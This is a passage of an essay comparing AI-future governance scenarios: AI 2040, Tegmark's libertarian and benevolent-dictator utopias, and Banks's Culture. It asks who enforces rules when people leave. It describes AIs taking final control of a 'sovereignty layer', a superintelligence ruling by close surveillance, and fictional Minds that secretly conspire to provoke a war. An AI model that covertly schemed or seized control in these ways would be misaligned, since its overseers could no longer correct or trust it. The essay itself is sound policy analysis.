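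The same critique warns that if people use AI for business, engineering and politics, whoever can monitor AI can monitor almost everything. *AI 2040* would guarantee that providers keep no record of customers' conversations, but only on computing equivalent to 100,000 H100s worldwide. It would allow a weaker, probabilistic guarantee on the equivalent of up to 100 million H100s, and no guarantee on up to 100 billion. The critique adds that nothing in the deal would stop a government from abandoning these promises while keeping the rest.

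Another reader thinks every such plan has this problem, because any group powerful enough to carry it out could choose a version that leaves the group in control. Kokotajlo answers that power can be concentrated to different degrees, and that several governments sharing control are far less dangerous than one dictator. He also says the plan would still work with many more private conversations and without the ban on releasing models. If he is right, the order could allow more privacy, and it should, because surveillance of ordinary conversations would give the political dissenters a good reason to leave.

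In 2040, once the AI systems are reliably safe, they become the enforcer. Humans still make policy, but the AIs take final control of what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer". If a president tried to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI in charge of them would refuse. Such an AI could also stop a government from crushing a harmless colony, or help the government crush it, depending on what the AI's designers had counted as legitimate.

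### Everyone becomes a possible colonist

In the epilogue of *AI 2040 Plan A*, superintelligence makes it possible to settle other galaxies, leaving is no longer unusual, and everyone receives a claim on resources in space. A reader commenting on the scenario estimates each person's expected share at about a ten-billionth of everything people could ever reach. If people could reach four billion galaxies, a common estimate, the fifty thousand would own about 20,000 of them, and the twenty who want a laboratory would own eight.

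People may sell their claims. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* objects that the rich would buy them up, as happened in Russia in the 1990s, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. The essay argues for banning sales instead. A ban would keep any one owner from becoming overwhelmingly powerful, but it would leave billions of independent owners, any of whom might do something reckless. Permitting sales would probably produce fewer owners with more power, so neither policy removes the need for enforcement.

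The essay describes several possible refinements. People might have to wait before selling, and a tenth of the resources might go to those who had behaved altruistically. The authorities might also distribute a tenth of everything immediately, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. Spacing out the distribution would improve safety the most. The authorities could learn from the first colonies' mistakes and change the terms for later ones, though this would not bring back a colony that had already gone wrong.

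All of this depends on somebody protecting the ownership claims. *On Owning Galaxies* ridicules the idea that people will soon be able to buy moons and galaxies with shares in an AI company, and attributes it to a lack of imagination about how different the future could be. A settler who reached another galaxy first could ignore a title deed from Earth unless something there enforced it.

The nightwatchman could do this, but the space governance supplement to *AI 2040* gives it narrower duties than Forethought's later proposal does. In the passage Forethought quotes from the supplement, the nightwatchman's only task is to stop colonists from sending probes to seize other people's resources. That would protect the neighbours' property but not anyone inside the colony.

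The epilogue forbids slavery and torture everywhere, as part of a set of universal rights. The supplement says an advanced AI might have to reflect for some time to work out exactly what the ban covers, including which experiences count as negative. The creators are counting on wiser AIs to settle this, but concede that such wisdom may be hard to produce and might not develop by default. Without it, colonists could leave under a rule that nobody knows how to apply to digital minds.

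### Colonists who tell an AI to keep them faithful

The longest argument about the epilogue began when a reader objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. A defender answered that the scenario bans slavery and torture. The defender added that it doesn't say whether members of a colony may leave, but that "you might enforce some kind of exit rights". The defender was not very worried, because they thought dogmatic settlers would be unlikely to keep the same dogma for more than a couple of thousand years.

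Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, doubted this because believers could tell an obedient AI to keep them faithful, and might compete to prove their loyalty by doing so. The defender thought few people would be both devout enough to want this and far-sighted enough to arrange it before settling space. Dai replied that it needs no foresight, because as soon as an AI can do this well, someone among billions of believers will ask it to, and others will copy them.

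Dai's argument is stronger. Doctrines have changed partly because believers died and their successors understood the texts differently, but an AI could preserve a doctrine exactly and correct each doubt as it arose. The defender may still be right that such colonies would hold only a small share of space, but that share could be enormous. If one person in a million made this request in a population of eight billion, those 8,000 believers would own about 3,200 galaxies, where their descendants might be born for billions of years.

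A right to leave would do little for those descendants because they would not want to go, like the imaginary people whom Nozick barred creators from designing. The defender suggests a rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up. A conversation beforehand might be enough for an adult on Earth, but somebody would have to teach a child in a distant galaxy about the alternatives in spite of her parents' AI. Alexander gives that job to UniGov's teachers, while the nightwatchman in the supplement has no such duty.

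Another participant would let a superintelligence work out what people would want if they had thought about it for much longer, then arrange the future to match. This might prevent the cruellest colonies, but nobody could leave on terms the superintelligence had rejected, so believers would have to trust its account of what they would want after enough thought.

### Tegmark's two utopias

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a dozen futures that might follow advanced AI. In his "libertarian utopia", humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligent machines live in peace because they respect one another's property. It has machine-only zones, mixed zones and human-only zones, which exclude enhanced humans and every machine with human-level intelligence. The farmers among the fifty thousand could move to a human-only zone and live much as they wished.

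The humans' safety would depend on the neighbouring machines continuing to respect their property. Humans could not defend it themselves, because the machines would be far more intelligent and control most of the economy. Rival machines might defend it to keep their own property secure, but they might also agree to take the humans' land while still respecting one another's. In his comparison of the futures, Tegmark counts humans in this one as unsafe.

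Property rights also provide no grounds for entering a private laboratory before a pathogen escapes. They could even protect someone who tortures digital minds, if the law treated a mind as part of the computer it ran on. A rule that each mind owns itself would outlaw this, but enforcing it would require searching private computers for captive minds.

In Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario, a single superintelligence runs the world and tries to make people flourish. It divides the Earth into sectors devoted to knowledge, art, pleasure, religion, traditional life and other pursuits, and everyone is free to move between them. Each sector has its own rules, but some rules apply everywhere, including bans on harming others, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence. The AI watches everyone closely enough to enforce them.

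This world offers plenty of internal exit but no external exit. The farmers and most of the political dissenters would find a suitable sector, though the dissenters could never govern themselves. The twenty could not open their laboratory. In Tegmark's account, gun enthusiasts resent the ban on weapons and some scientists resent the ban on building superintelligence, but they keep quiet because resistance would be suicidal.

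The AI stays within its limits only because its makers gave it good goals. If they made a mistake, their descendants could neither correct it nor move out of the AI's reach. The dictator also has a much broader role than a nightwatchman, so its makers would have had to define human flourishing correctly as well as make the AI obey.

### The Culture and its Peace Faction

The Culture is a spacefaring civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its people live on ships and huge artificial habitats run by immensely intelligent AIs called Minds. They have no money and nothing recognisable as a state. In *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), Banks argues that life in space favours this kind of society. A ship or habitat has to supply nearly all its own needs, and one that can move is hard for a ruler to besiege. The ruler could destroy it, but would lose what it contributed to the economy. Banks adds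 that killing a hundred rebels usually creates more than a hundred new ones.

His argument works best against a ruler who wants taxes or obedience. A ruler who wanted only to stop a plague would lose nothing they cared about by destroying an empty laboratory, but would still hesitate because innocent people would probably live next door.

The Culture has manners instead of laws, and people who behave badly stop getting invited to parties. Murderers are offered treatment, and a machine called a slap-drone then follows them everywhere to stop them killing again. This is humane and probably effective for ordinary murder, but a drone that arrives afterwards is useless against someone whose first crime would kill billions. Protection from such a person has to come from the Minds, who run the places where people live and could notice most dangerous projects early.

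When the Culture in Banks's novels went to war with the Idirans, a religious and expansionist species, the Peace Faction refused to fight and broke away, and the majority let it go. That was generous in wartime, but it is an easy test of whether a society can survive exit, because the people who left were more peaceful than those who stayed. A faction that left to build a weapon the majority had renounced would have been a harder test.

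Nobody outranks the Minds, so only their character and one another's opinion restrain them. According to Banks's notes, the AIs who design new Minds make them want to live and to enjoy understanding things. Reading people's thoughts without permission is taboo, and in the novel *Excession* (1996) other ships shun a Mind that does it but do not stop it. Banks evidently did not believe that good character would always be enough, because in the same novel several Minds secretly conspire to provoke a war they consider justified, and other Minds uncover the plot only after it has begun.

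### How the answers compare

| Scenario | Who may leave, and with what? | Which rules still bind them? | Who would notice a breach? | Who could stop it in time? | What restrains the enforcer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040*, slowdown | Governments make the deal, and only licensed customers may buy AI chips | Limits on chips and AI in every participating country | Inspectors at factories and data centres, if the project is large | The United States and China, for large AI projects | Rivalry between the two, and public research |
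| *AI 2040*, epilogue | Anyone with a claim on space | Property rights and bans on slavery and torture | Perhaps an AI on each probe | The same AI | The creators discuss options but leave this open |
| Libertarian utopia | Anyone, with whatever they own | Property rights | Neighbours, if it affects them | Whoever is strongest | Self-interest |
| Benevolent dictator | Nobody may leave the order, but anyone may change sector | Universal rules and those of the new sector | The ruling AI | The ruling AI | The goals its makers gave it |
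| The Culture | Anyone, as the Peace Faction did | Manners | Minds, if any are near | Other Minds | Conscience and reputation |

Only in the benevolent dictator scenario can people's freedoms never undermine their protections. This is because nobody can leave the AI's jurisdiction, and everyone must trust that one AI completely. Many people would reject those terms, but the scenario shows that a world can offer great variety without letting anyone escape oversight.

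The slowdown in *AI 2040* is consistent with people leaving, but in a narrower range of cases. It can tolerate a small group leaving with a few chips, as long as training a dangerous AI takes vastly more. It is much less secure against a pathogen, and its protection against AI weakens as algorithms improve.

The libertarian utopia and the epilogue of *AI 2040* both depend on an enforcer but barely describe it. The epilogue's nightwatchman could be that enforcer, but only if its duties went well beyond protecting property. Goldstein and Salib's federation has a similar weakness, while Alexander's Archipelago is at least explicit about its enforcer.

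Banks mostly assumes that nobody in the Culture who could cause a catastrophe wants to. This is partly justified, because people who can have almost anything they like gain little by defecting. In the earlier model of who leaves, abundance would reduce G, the gain from the forbidden act, so most would-be defectors would stay or leave harmlessly. It would not deter someone who wanted destruction for its own sake, and a society of trillions would probably contain a few such people.

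As a novelist, Banks didn't have to explain how every ship gets inspected, and his notes already explain more than most novelists do. Tegmark wanted readers to decide what kind of future they would like, so he could fairly leave others to work out how to police a dangerous laboratory. His failure to say who protects property in the libertarian utopia is harder to excuse, because property is the only thing keeping the peace there.

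*AI 2040* also leaves much unsaid, for good reasons. It covers a decade in which hardly anyone could found an independent colony, and the AI Futures Project lists its space governance plan under "Speculative Analysis". According to Astral Codex Ten, the project moved space out of the main story because it feared that talk of auctioning galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. The project expects much wiser AIs to settle most of the details. But some must be settled before the colonists leave. Unless the nightwatchman already has orders to let people out of a colony, nobody on Earth could reach the first captives in time to help them.
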